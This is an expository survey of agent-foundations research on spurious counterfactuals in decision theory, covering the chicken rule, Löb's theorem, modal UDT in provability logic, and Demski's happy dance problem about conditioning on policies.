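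One action dominates another if its true utility and its first-tried utility are both higher than the other action's first-tried utility. An action is safe if it dominates every action that truly pays more and no action that truly pays less dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. (An extra rule breaks ties.)

Löb's theorem explains why domination matters. Suppose one action dominates another, and PA proves that the agent doesn't take the dominated action. The agent then records the first utility it tries for that action. It records something higher for the dominating action, whichever of that action's two numbers it turns out to be, so it doesn't take the dominated one. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if PA proves the agent doesn't take the dominated action, then the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem,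 PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the dominated action.

For example, suppose taking the $5 has a true utility of 5 and taking the $10 has a true utility of 10. If the agent first tries a utility of 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, the $5 dominates the $10, because its true and first-tried utilities are both 5, which is more than the 0 first tried for the $10. The agent takes the $5, as in the Löbian derivation.

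Now suppose the agent first tries infinity for both actions, where infinity is a symbol that ranks above every number. The true utility of the $5 is not higher than infinity, so the $5 doesn't dominate the $10. The $10 is therefore safe, and the agent takes it. We can also show this directly. If PA proved that the agent won't take one of the bills, the agent would record infinity for that bill and would take a bill for which it recorded infinity. PA would then have proved that the bill the agent takes pays an infinite amount, which is false. So if PA is sound, it has no such proof for either bill, and the agent finds only the true utilities.

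With more actions, the agent can get a payoff between the worst and the best. Suppose three actions truly pay 1, 5 and 10, and the agent first tries 20, 6 and 0 for them. The action that pays 5 dominates the one that pays 10, because 5 and 6 are both higher than 0. The action that pays 1 doesn't dominate the one that pays 5, because 1 is lower than 6, so the agent gets 5. If it first tried 0 instead of 6 for the middle action, the action that pays 1 would dominate both others, and the agent would take it.

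Trying infinity first has the same effect as the chicken rule, since any action the agent could prove it doesn't take would provably yield infinite utility, and the agent would take it. If there is a highest possible utility, the agent can try that first instead. Benson-Tilsen concludes that "playing chicken" in this sense is the only way to guarantee the best result. To see why, suppose that action *a* has the lowest first-tried utility and that some possible payoff is higher than that utility. In a universe where another action *b* yields this higher payoff, *b* dominates *a*, so the agent never takes *a*, even if *a* would yield far more.

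This conclusion is about guarantees for agents that record the first provable utility for each action. It also assumes that the designer chooses the search order knowing the possible actions and payoffs but not which action pays what. A designer who knows that the bills pay $5 and $10 can choose many other orders that lead to the $10. The result also doesn't apply to an agent that keeps the highest utility it finds for each action, like the one Slepnev described in 2010.

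### Self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen is not entirely happy with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. Nesov compares the rule with the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, in which a program does the opposite of what the supposed decider predicts. Similarly, Slepnev's agent would take any action it proved it would not take.

But Nesov points out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma only statements such as "A() = C" have to be unprovable. "If A() = C, then B() = C" can remain provable, and the agent needs only this to cooperate. He suggests that controlling an event might mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own action. Benson-Tilsen takes the theorem about search orders as some evidence that agents who know every consequence of their beliefs may have to give up some self-knowledge. This is a reason to study logical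 uncertainty, where agents don't know all those consequences.

Anyone who reasons in set theory can still prove that the agent takes one box by following Slepnev's two lemmas, because set theory proves that PA is sound. The agent acts only on proofs in PA, so this proof of A() ≠ 2 does not make it return 2, contrary to one reader's objection. If the agent used set theory in step 1, the argument would still work, but it would require assuming that set theory is sound.

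*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) draws a similar distinction. If the universe is deterministic, an observer outside it could in principle predict everything that happens, but a predictor inside it might not be able to. The agent only needs its own proof system to be unable to predict its choice. The chicken rule doesn't help the outside observer, because set theory proves that A() = 2 is false and therefore proves "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000". The observer needs some other way to find out what the agent would have got by taking both boxes.

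### Would the agent delete the rule?

Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether an agent that could rewrite its own source code would keep the rule. The agent never acts on the rule if PA is sound, but what it would do if PA proved "A() ≠ a" still matters, because without the rule an agent with the wrong search order takes the $5. The agent also can't establish that it never acts on the rule. It would have to prove in PA that PA never proves "A() ≠ a", and PA can't prove that anything is unprovable. This removes one reason for deleting the rule, though the agent might find another.

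### Brain scans

In *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, Leong imagines an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose and never pictures a number at any other time. From brain scans, one can prove that it will picture a 5, without first proving which bill it will take. One can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will picture a 10. Supposing that it takes the $10 therefore means it pictures both numbers, which is a contradiction, so one can derive any utility for the $10. Leong concludes that the chicken rule doesn't help, because the proof is about something correlated with the choice rather than the choice itself. A second version replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor's forecast.

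This objection seems too hasty when applied to an agent with an oracle. Suppose the agent's proof system proves that the agent won't picture a 10, and that it must picture a 10 to take the $10. The system then also proves that the agent won't take the $10. The chicken rule makes the agent take the $10 if there is any such proof, whatever its intermediate steps, so a sound proof system can't prove both facts about this agent. An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable, because it may find the absurd utility first and stop before it proves that it won't take the $10.

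The scans do reveal a different weakness. Suppose they show a 10, and the agent adds this result to its axioms. It can then prove that it won't take the $5, so it immediately takes the $5. An agent that follows the chicken rule can't safely accept reports about its own future choice, even from a source that is reliable about everyone else.

Leong calls the rule a hack because it removes one contradiction without explaining how to construct a counterfactual. That seems fair, since Slepnev's agent still relies on material conditionals, and the rule only ensures that none of them is provable merely because its antecedent is provably false.

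### Without an oracle

For Newcomb's problem, Nesov describes a limited version of the rule that an agent can use if it has to search for proofs itself. Suppose the two sensible conditionals have proofs of length at most L. An agent that goes through proofs in order of length finds them after some known number of steps, unless a spurious conditional leads it to decide earlier. Before this search, the agent looks for proofs that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds such a proof. This first search has to cover proofs up to slightly longer than 2L.

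The 2L limit rules out harmful spurious conditionals, which must have proofs no longer than L. Together with the sensible conditional about the same action, such a conditional implies that the agent doesn't take that action. Combining the two proofs gives a proof at most slightly longer than 2L, so the agent would have found it in the first search and taken the action. A sound system therefore contains no such spurious proof.

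Nesov's version works only if the designer knows L. A reader also pointed out that the length of the first search is part of the agent's source code, so changing it might change the length of proofs about the agent. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the sensible conditionals follow from the text of U() alone. In general, the designer needs a bound on L that still holds after the first search is lengthened to match it.

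In 2023, another LessWrong user arrived at the rule independently from proof theory, inspired by the trick J. Barkley Rosser used to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. This user's agent searches proofs in order of length for one that gives an action's utility. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action. The agent needs no oracle, and its designer doesn't need to know L. If the shortest proof of any utility for an action has length n, PA can't have a proof shorter than n that the agent won't take that action.

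This guarantee is weaker than Nesov's because the agent stops at the first utility it finds, and a spurious conditional may have a shorter proof than the sensible one. The proof that the agent won't take the action can come after the agent has stopped searching. The author suggests continuing the search for, say, another hundred steps. But if the universe program contains a long calculation, the sensible proof may be much longer than that, and Nesov's argument requires the agent to search past that proof.

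The post also includes a joke version of the rule for people, in which anyone who considers an option and concludes "I would definitely not do that" has to do it at once. So someone walking by a lake who wonders about jumping in can't dismiss the idea and has to think about what the swim would be like.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related rule for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent uses epsilon-exploration, which means it takes each action with a small probability to find out what the action leads to. The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore, and a good way to ensure this is to have it take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. After enough similar choices between the bills, it would learn that the $10 is worth $10.

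An agent that explores might still learn the wrong lesson about other choices. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal. If the explorer steals only as a rare experiment, it may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee the theft or sees no point in punishing a single lapse. The explorer then learns that it gains by stealing. But if it stole regularly, the interviewer would notice and not hire it.

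### Someone else's choice

The chicken rule works because the agent can act on a proof about itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows by example that a fixed program of some other kind can't do this. The paper's procedure starts with the best outcome and returns the first action that PA proves to lead to it. If there is none, it tries the next-best outcome. An agent that runs the procedure on itself gets the best outcome it can provably attain, even without an explicit chicken rule.

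Suppose someone uses the procedure to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. The payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the procedure considers Med before High. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. The procedure therefore recommends Med. The program returns Low whatever anyone proves about it, so nothing prevents the spurious proof.

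## Agents in provability logic: which worlds they suppose

The chicken rule and Soares and Fallenstein's procedure both make an agent's action depend on what PA proves about that action. In 2014, Slepnev proposed describing such agents in provability logic, a simple language for saying that something is provable. One can use it to calculate what an agent will do and which situations it takes into account when it considers an action it won't take.

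### A language for "it is provable that"

Provability logic adds the box □ to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". As before, □S means "PA proves S". If ⊥ stands for an absurdity such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ means "PA is inconsistent". Löb's theorem becomes a law of this logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the law first appeared in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not cover arithmetic.

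Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* (2014) collects the results that make the logic useful for studying agents. The logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence of arithmetic that has that form. A computer can always determine whether the logic proves a given formula, which no computer can do for PA. If a self-referential definition of p mentions p only inside boxes, some formula without p satisfies it, and all such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, the definition of Henkin's sentence is p ↔ □p ("p is true if and only if PA proves p"), and a plain truth such as 0 = 0 satisfies it.

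In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used provability logic to build players that can read each other's source code. These players can cooperate with players whose code differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with a player that defects.

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev applies the logic to decisions in general. His simplest agent is a sentence A that is true exactly when PA proves A → O, where O is the outcome the agent wants. The agent has two "actions", being true and being false. If O is A itself, A → O is trivially provable, so A is true and the outcome occurs. If O is "not A", A has to be false for O to be true. PA can't prove A → not A, because A would then be true and PA would have proved a falsehood. So A is false, and the outcome occurs again. In this second case, the solution of the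 definition is □⊥, which means PA proves that A is true if and only if PA is inconsistent.

### Modal UDT

The full agent, called modal UDT, uses the same search as Soares and Fallenstein's procedure:

```
A():
    for each utility u, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u", return a
    return a default action
```

The definition requires a provability oracle, but if the universe is also a formula of the logic, a computer can work out what the agent does. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes the translation, in which one writes the agent as a program with an oracle, shows that its output satisfies a self-referential definition of the right kind, and solves that definition.

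Suppose the agent faces the ordinary choice between $5 and $10, and first checks whether PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". If PA did, the agent would take the $5 and get only $5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore moves on to "A() = 10 → U() = 10", which follows from the text of U(), and takes the $10 without ever looking for a proof that the $10 is worth nothing.

This agent doesn't need a separate chicken rule, for much the same reason as Benson-Tilsen's agent that tries infinity first. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would stop in its first round. If PA is sound, this can happen only when the agent gets the best outcome.

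PA can still prove spurious conditionals about actions the agent rejects. If the agent checks the $10 first, the first sentence it considers is provable. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent takes the $10, and therefore also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". This does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome. When Fallenstein raised this possibility in the discussion of Slepnev's post, the user orthonormal replied that "we don't need to eliminate all spurious counterfactuals, only the malignant ones". Unlike the agent with the chicken rule, modal UDT can be predictable to its own proof system, as long as it gets the best outcome.

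### Optimality and evil problems

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal in a certain sense, after working out an earlier version with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares. The theorem covers problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, written as formulas of provability logic. The problems must also be "provably extensional", meaning the logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that if modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus φ instead of PA alone, it gets the best outcome any agent could get.

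In the proof, the axiom φ states which outcome each action actually leads to, so the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to something better, because it would then take that action and the statement it proved would be false. The theorem seems rather weak, since φ contains the answer. A later version assumes less, using only axioms which state that PA is consistent, that PA with this axiom added is consistent, and so on up to some level. How many levels the agent needs depends on the problem.

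No single agent is optimal for every such problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone showed this with what Fallenstein calls "evil" problems. An evil problem is written against a particular decision theory, say modal UDT with PA. It gives second prize to any agent that takes the action that theory recommends in this very problem, and first prize to any agent that takes a different one. Modal UDT with PA can therefore win only second prize, while a program that always takes another action wins first.

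Any other program that took the same action as modal UDT would also get second prize, so the problem is provably extensional and does not penalise modal UDT for its source code. The theorem still holds because one can choose φ after seeing the problem. With a suitable φ, modal UDT becomes a different agent and wins first prize, but someone can then write an evil problem against the new agent.

One reader objected that a rival does better than the victim of an evil problem because it has more information, not because it is wiser. On this view, the problem only involves a question slightly too hard for the victim. The rival wins by thinking longer, and the victim would do just as well if someone told it what the rival had decided.

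### Models of PA with extra numbers

We need the idea of a model to explain what modal UDT supposes when it considers an action it won't take. A model of PA is a collection of objects, with an addition and a multiplication, in which all the axioms of PA are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the standard model. PA also has other models, which contain these numbers and further objects, each larger than every ordinary number.

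PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA. Since PA can't refute "PA is inconsistent", there are models in which this sentence is true. In such a model, one of the extra objects counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. It satisfies PA's definition of such a code, although no finite list of formulas corresponds to it.

When modal UDT finds a proof of "A() = a → U() = u", it has therefore shown that U() = u in every model where A() = a. Fallenstein calls these models "impossible possible worlds". They resemble the impossible worlds that Nolan added to the closest-worlds account, but they have a definite rule about what to hold fixed, which is everything that PA proves, including that 7 × 8 = 56.

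In the choice between the two bills, we can say exactly which models these are. If the agent checks the $5 first, it takes the $5 exactly when PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". Taking the $5 pays $5, so a proof of that conditional amounts to a proof of A() ≠ 5. The statement "A() = 5" is therefore true exactly when PA proves its negation. Slepnev's sentence is defined the same way, so the solution is the same, and the agent takes the $5 exactly in those models where PA is inconsistent. U() returns 5 in all of them, so the agent reaches the right conclusion about the money even though it makes the very strange supposition that PA is inconsistent.

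Fallenstein found, similarly, that an agent that plays chicken takes an action it really rejects only in models where it is provable that the agent doesn't take that action. For example, suppose that PA really proves one utility for each action of Slepnev's agent in Newcomb's problem. A real proof is also a proof in every model, so the agent finds these utilities in every model. If a model also contained a proof of a different utility for some action, it would contain a proof that the agent doesn't take that action. So in a model where no action is provably rejected, the chicken rule doesn't apply, and the agent finds only the utilities it really finds and makes the same choice as in reality.

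### The $10 that is worth nothing if provably refused

The strangeness matters when the payoff itself depends on what is provable. Fallenstein's example is a variant of the choice between two bills:

```
U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 10", return 0
    otherwise, return 10
```

If PA is sound, any agent that takes the $10 gets $10, because PA can't prove that the agent doesn't take it. A program that simply returns 10 therefore gets $10, but modal UDT takes the $5.

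Let C be the sentence "if A() = 10, then PA proves A() ≠ 10". Fallenstein shows that PA proves C, by first showing that C follows from its own provability:

1. Suppose that PA proves C. Then PA also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0", because the universe pays 0 when the agent takes the $10 and provably doesn't take it.
2. PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5", so the agent's search ends at the latest when it reaches this sentence. It never looks for proofs that an action pays 0.
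3. If the agent takes the $10, it must therefore have found a proof that the $10 pays either 10 or 5.
4. PA would then prove two different utilities for the $10, and so it would prove A() ≠ 10.

Steps 2 to 4 show C, the statement that if A() = 10, then PA proves A() ≠ 10. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves that if C is provable, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C. If the agent took the $10, PA would have proved that it didn't, so the agent takes the $5.

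PA therefore proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0", and this isn't vacuous, because PA doesn't prove A() ≠ 10. If it did, it would also prove that taking the $10 leads to the best outcome, and the agent would take it. There are models in which the agent takes the $10, and in every such model it gets nothing. But this is because those models contain a "proof" that the agent doesn't take the $10, and in reality there would be no such proof.

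An agent whose axioms also state that PA is sound would prove that taking the $10 pays 10, and take it. But as Fallenstein notes, one can then rewrite the universe so that it checks what the stronger system proves. The optimality theorem doesn't apply to the example because PA can't prove that any two agents that take the $10 get the same payoff, although they do. PA can't rule out that it is consistent and yet proves its own inconsistency. In that case, an agent that takes the $10 if and only if PA is consistent would take it and get 0, while a program that always returns 10 would get 10.

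### First-person and third-person counterfactuals

In *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015), Fallenstein calls a counterfactual first-person if an agent considers it while deciding what to do, and third-person if someone considers it while judging whether another agent should have acted differently. Modal UDT uses first-person counterfactuals to choose its action. A theorem that the agent chooses optimally needs third-person ones, because the theorem compares what the agent got with what was available.

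That comparison can use either a "physical" counterfactual, which is about whether a different agent in the same place would have done better, or a "logical" counterfactual, which is about what would have happened if the same agent had returned another action. The optimality theorem uses physical counterfactuals, which we can evaluate by running a different program in the same universe. Fallenstein recalls that she, Easwaran and Soares chose them because they seemed easier to reason about, even though one really seems to care about logical counterfactuals.

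Modal UDT fails on evil problems by the physical standard, because it does worse than the program that always takes the other action. But by the logical standard it could not have done better, because if modal UDT itself had returned the other action, the universe would have predicted that action too and still given it second prize.

Fallenstein proposes a definition of logical third-person counterfactuals that also uses PA. Under this definition, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent rejects the action. If PA does prove that the agent rejects it, there is no model of PA in which the agent takes the action, and the definition gives no answer. It also gives none if the outcome differs between models in which the agent takes the action.

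For a program that always returns Low, the definition assigns no payoff to the other actions, which avoids the mistake that Soares and Fallenstein's procedure makes. This seems reasonable, because the formula for such a program contains only constants and connectives. If the universe is "true and (false or not true)", for example, nothing in the formula shows which constants stand for the agent's action and which belong to the universe, so there is no fact about what to change.

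If the definition assigns an outcome to every action, modal UDT takes the action with the best assigned outcome. In the example with the $10, the definition assigns 0 to taking the $10, so taking the $5 counts as the best action. Fallenstein considers this worse than assigning no outcome, because there is no warning that the agent may choose badly. There is such a warning in a universe that rewards one action if PA is consistent and the other if it isn't. PA can't prove what either action leads to, so the definition assigns no outcome and nobody expects the agent to choose well.

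### The agent that simulates its predictor

An agent can also lose money through implications that seem correct. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), LaVictoire works out two versions of Newcomb's problem. In each, one player searches all proofs in PA, and the other searches proofs in set theory up to some large length. Set theory has stronger axioms and proves that PA is sound, but the player that uses PA can compute for longer. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take just that box.

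In the first version, the agent uses set theory and the predictor uses PA. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does by tracing the search step by step. Set theory can prove this, and can also prove that PA's theorems are true. It therefore proves that the predictor expects one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent finds that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

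In the second version, the players swap proof systems. Now the predictor's search is finite, and PA can trace it and prove whether the second box is full:

- If it is full, PA proves "A() = 2 → U() = 1,001,000", so the agent takes both boxes.
- If it is empty, PA proves "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" and nothing better, so the agent again takes both boxes.

Set theory has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the second box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

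The agent has proved that the predictor expects it to take both boxes. It has also proved "A() = 1 → U() = 0", which is true because the second box is empty. This conditional doesn't come from a proof of A() ≠ 1, so the chicken rule has nothing to correct. If PA proved A() ≠ 1, it would also prove that taking one box yields $1,001,000. The agent would then stop in its first round with an action that really yields that amount, which is impossible when the second box is empty.

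A commenter on the post grants that taking both boxes might be right here, since the agent's proof system cannot prove that the predictor's is consistent, but still finds it worrying that PA proves the conditional with $0 and not the one with $1,000,000, when one might have expected both or neither. The agent chose well by Fallenstein's logical definition, because taking one box "leads to" $0, but badly by the physical standard, because a program that always takes one box gets the million. Set theory quickly proves what such a program will do.

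The result doesn't depend on the limit on proof length. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives the predictor an oracle for everything set theory proves. The agent gets a stronger oracle but weaker axioms, and it still ends up with an empty second box. Extra axioms don't always make a predictor reliable either. According to *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, even PA with a hundred levels of consistency axioms can't predict every modal UDT agent that uses plain PA.

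### Graphs, proofs and fairness

Soares and Fallenstein present two ways to formalize reasoning about impossible actions, one using proof search and the other using graphs. Causal decision theory can represent a problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, the agent cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets the action to the desired value and follows the consequences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, this changes the agent's move but not the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects.

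The repair is to add a point to the graph for the algorithm A() itself, with arrows to both players' moves, and to change that point instead. Both moves then change together, so the agent compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. But whoever draws this graph has to recognise that two machines run the same algorithm, even if one program is in another language or deliberately obscured. The graph also has to represent an opponent that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein know of no rule for how changing the output of one algorithm should affect others that merely resemble it or contain a rough model of it.

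Proof search doesn't require anyone to draw the graph, but the agent depends on what PA can prove. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak when other agents search for proofs about what this agent will do. The method also doesn't extend easily to random environments, where an agent needs expected utilities instead of a proof of one outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein do not limit their goal to fair problems. They want a procedure that identifies the best action in every setting, including those where other agents predict it. Fallenstein's optimality theorem counts a problem as fair if the outcome provably depends only on the action. Slepnev, in his post on modal fixed points, suggests instead that a problem is fair if every action implies some outcome and the agent can prove these implications. The two standards come apart in the cases above:

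| Problem | Does the payoff depend only on the action? | Does PA prove a payoff for each action? | Modal UDT gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary $5 and $10 | yes, provably | yes | $10 |
| Evil problem | yes, provably | yes | second prize |
| $10 worth nothing if provably refused | yes, but not provably | yes | $5 |
| Simulated predictor | no | yes | $1,000 |

All four problems are fair by Slepnev's standard. He says these are exactly the problems where his approach "obviously gives the right answer", but that is true only if we also judge what the agent could have got by the implications it can prove.

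## The happy dance problem: conditioning on a policy

An agent that chooses by proof is stuck when it can't prove what its actions lead to. To get around this, researchers give the agent degrees of belief in mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted. They call this logical uncertainty. Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of π might sensibly assign a 10 per cent probability to its being 7, even though the digit is fixed. Similarly, an agent can be unsure what A() returns. It can then estimate the probability that U() = u given that A() = a, instead of looking for a proof of "A() = a → U() = u". It weights each utility by this conditional probability and sums the results to get the expected utility of a.

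Conditional probability avoids the vacuous truths that make the material conditional misleading. Even if an agent is 99 per cent sure that it will take the $10, the probability of U() = 0 given A() = 5 depends only on the remaining 1 per cent, where it takes the $5. If the agent has read the text of U(), it expects $5 in all of those cases and values the $5 bill correctly.

This works only while the agent assigns some probability to taking the $5. If it becomes certain that A() = 10, the conditional probability given A() = 5 is 0/0. As Benson-Tilsen points out, the problem of spurious counterfactuals becomes the problem of conditioning on statements with probability 0.

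### Trying the other action now and then

A program that compares two actions may still estimate the value of the one it never takes, but nothing corrects the estimate if it is wrong. Garrabrant describes how this happens in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. A rich enough trader can lower the expected utility of an action by betting that it would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

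Garrabrant discusses epsilon-exploration as a possible fix and compares it to the chicken rule. If the agent takes each action occasionally, no action has probability zero, and a trader who bets on false consequences eventually loses money. *Musings on Exploration* explains that both rules preserve some case in which the agent takes the action, so there is something to condition on. It also warns that "conditionals are not counterfactuals".

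An agent that explores must sometimes take a worse option. If it explores once in a hundred choices, and then picks a bill at random, it takes the $5 once in two hundred choices and loses an average of 2.5 cents per choice. That loss is small, but if one of the options is to drive off a cliff, the agent has to do so occasionally to keep its estimate accurate.

The estimates can also measure the wrong thing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls it unsatisfactory to make an agent uncertain about its own action merely to avoid dividing by zero. Its example closely resembles the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The conditional probability is well defined there, but it mixes the action's effects with whatever would have made the agent take it.

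### Why condition on a policy?

Conditioning on an action can also go wrong when the agent has just observed something. In another example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict the agent. The researcher writes a message that demands $100 million and explains the whole arrangement. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

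Suppose the message arrives. Given that the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An agent that compares these conditional expectations pays, although paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

Before the message arrives, the chance of a scandal is 0.4 per cent whatever the agent's policy. An agent that always pays receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is about $100 million. An agent that always refuses loses only $0.6 million on average. Updateless decision theory is attractive because it picks the policy that is best as judged before the message, and then carries it out.

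An agent that evaluates policies by conditional probability needs a statement to condition on. In Wei Dai's formulation, it conditions on the statement that its algorithm always follows the policy, but this leaves open how to express the statement in terms of observations and actions. One could add a variable for the policy and specify the probability of everything else given each of its values. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski calls this cheating, because anyone who can fill in those probabilities already knows how to condition on a policy. He thinks this shortcut kept people from noticing that updateless decision theory is hard to define even without logical uncertainty.

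Another option is to write the policy as a material conditional, "observation → act". Demski's happy dance problem, whose ideas he credits mainly to Garrabrant, shows a flaw in conditioning on a policy written this way.

### The dance that seems to bring the money

An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can choose whether to do a happy dance. The dance is embarrassing, so receiving the money is worth $1,000 if the agent doesn't dance and $900 if it does. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to receiving the money, and a probability of 0.8 to dancing if it receives it.

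Conditioning on "win → dance" removes the one outcome that contradicts it, winning without dancing, and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Conditioning on "win → no dance" instead removes the outcome of winning and dancing.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Given "win → dance" | Given "win → no dance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | $0 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
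| Money and dance | $900 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Expected utility | | | $400 | $167 |

The agent therefore prefers the policy of dancing, apparently because dancing makes the money more likely. But the dance comes after the money and does not affect it. The right comparison is between a 50% chance of $900, worth $450, and a 50% chance of $1,000, worth $500.

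The problem comes from the row for "no money", where both material conditionals are vacuously true. Conditioning on either one therefore removes only outcomes in which the agent wins, which lowers the probability of winning. The policy the agent considers less likely lowers it more, because it removes more of those outcomes. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that it would dance, the gap widens. The probability of winning is then 0.45/0.95, about 0.47, given "win → dance", but only 0.05/0.55, about 0.09, given "win → no dance".

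With these payoffs, the agent prefers dancing whenever its probability of dancing if it wins is above about 0.54. Below that, it correctly chooses not to dance. Expecting to dance therefore gives the agent a reason to dance, much as the agent with the two bills takes the $5 because it can prove that it will.

### An agent that knows it won't dance

A reader objected that an updateless agent would presumably never dance, so it shouldn't believe that it probably will. Demski admitted that he hadn't thought of this when he wrote the post. One could answer that an updateless agent chooses from a fixed starting point and doesn't learn, so its expectations about itself need not be accurate. Demski found this unsatisfying because being wrong about oneself seems a particularly bad way to fail.

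Requiring the agent to predict itself correctly still leaves two stable possibilities. If it is certain that it won't dance, conditioning on "win → dance" leaves no chance of money, so it doesn't dance. If it is certain that it will dance, conditioning on "win → no dance" rules out the money instead, so it dances. The second agent has accurate beliefs and still loses $100 every time it wins.

Demski replies that an agent told to choose the better of the two possibilities would be asking which stable set of beliefs each policy leads to, and the original probabilities over outcomes don't give that information. He also doubts that this rule works in general, for example with a predictor that simulates the agent in an unusual way. He still regards the happy dance as an example of how not to define updateless decision theory, but concedes that a full treatment would have to deal with such self-reference.

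### Keeping the chance of winning fixed

Garrabrant (2017) had already noticed, in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, that conditioning on the material conditional shifts the probability of the observation. Suppose there are two observations and two actions, with all four combinations equally likely. Conditioning on "first observation → first action" removes one combination, which lowers the probability of the first observation from 1/2 to 1/3. It seems more natural that choosing how to respond to an observation shouldn't change how likely the observation is.

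Garrabrant's alternative is to raise the conditional probability of the action given the observation to 1 and otherwise change the distribution as little as possible. He measures the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result depends on the direction in which the divergence is taken, because it isn't symmetric. In the direction he chooses, the first observation keeps its probability of 1/2, all of which goes to the first action, and the two combinations with the second observation stay at 1/4 each. In the dance problem, this method keeps the chance of money at 0.5, and the agent doesn't dance.

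But sometimes a policy should change the probability of an observation. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box when it sees that box is full. An agent that treats the probability of a full box as fixed takes both boxes, so a good predictor leaves the second one empty.

Demski points out that the probabilities of the outcomes don't contain enough information to tell the two problems apart. For example, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both on seeing the million, and the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. The agent then sees a full box and takes only that one with probability 0.4, sees a full box and takes both with probability 0.1, and sees an empty box with probability 0.5. These are the same probabilities as in the table for the dance. A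 rule that uses only these probabilities therefore can't recommend leaving the $1,000 without also recommending the dance.

Garrabrant suggests treating the predictor's simulation as another instance of the agent and conditioning on the policy for both instances at once. The simulated agent's response can then change what the real agent sees. He finds this unsatisfying too, because someone has to know in advance where all the copies are.

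### What the program returns on each input

Another fix treats the agent as a function A that takes an observation and returns an action. The agent then conditions on "A(win) = dance", which is true or false even if no money arrives. Demski's post calls such statements "observation counterfactuals" because they describe what the agent's code would do on inputs it may never receive.

This gives the right answer in both problems. The money doesn't depend on what A would return, so its probability is 0.5 given either "A(win) = dance" or "A(win) = no dance". In the transparent Newcomb problem just described, the second box is full with probability 0.8 given that A would take only that box, and 0.2 given that it would take both. The extra information comes from splitting the "no money" row in two, according to what the agent would have done if it had won.

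Demski worries that this repair takes counterfactual facts for granted. He tests for this by asking whether a statement about what the agent does if it wins can still be either true or false when the agent doesn't win. "Win → dance" is automatically true when the agent doesn't win, and the probability of dancing given a win is undefined if a win has probability zero. But "A(win) = dance" can still be either true or false, so anyone who uses it accepts that there is a fact about what the agent would have done.

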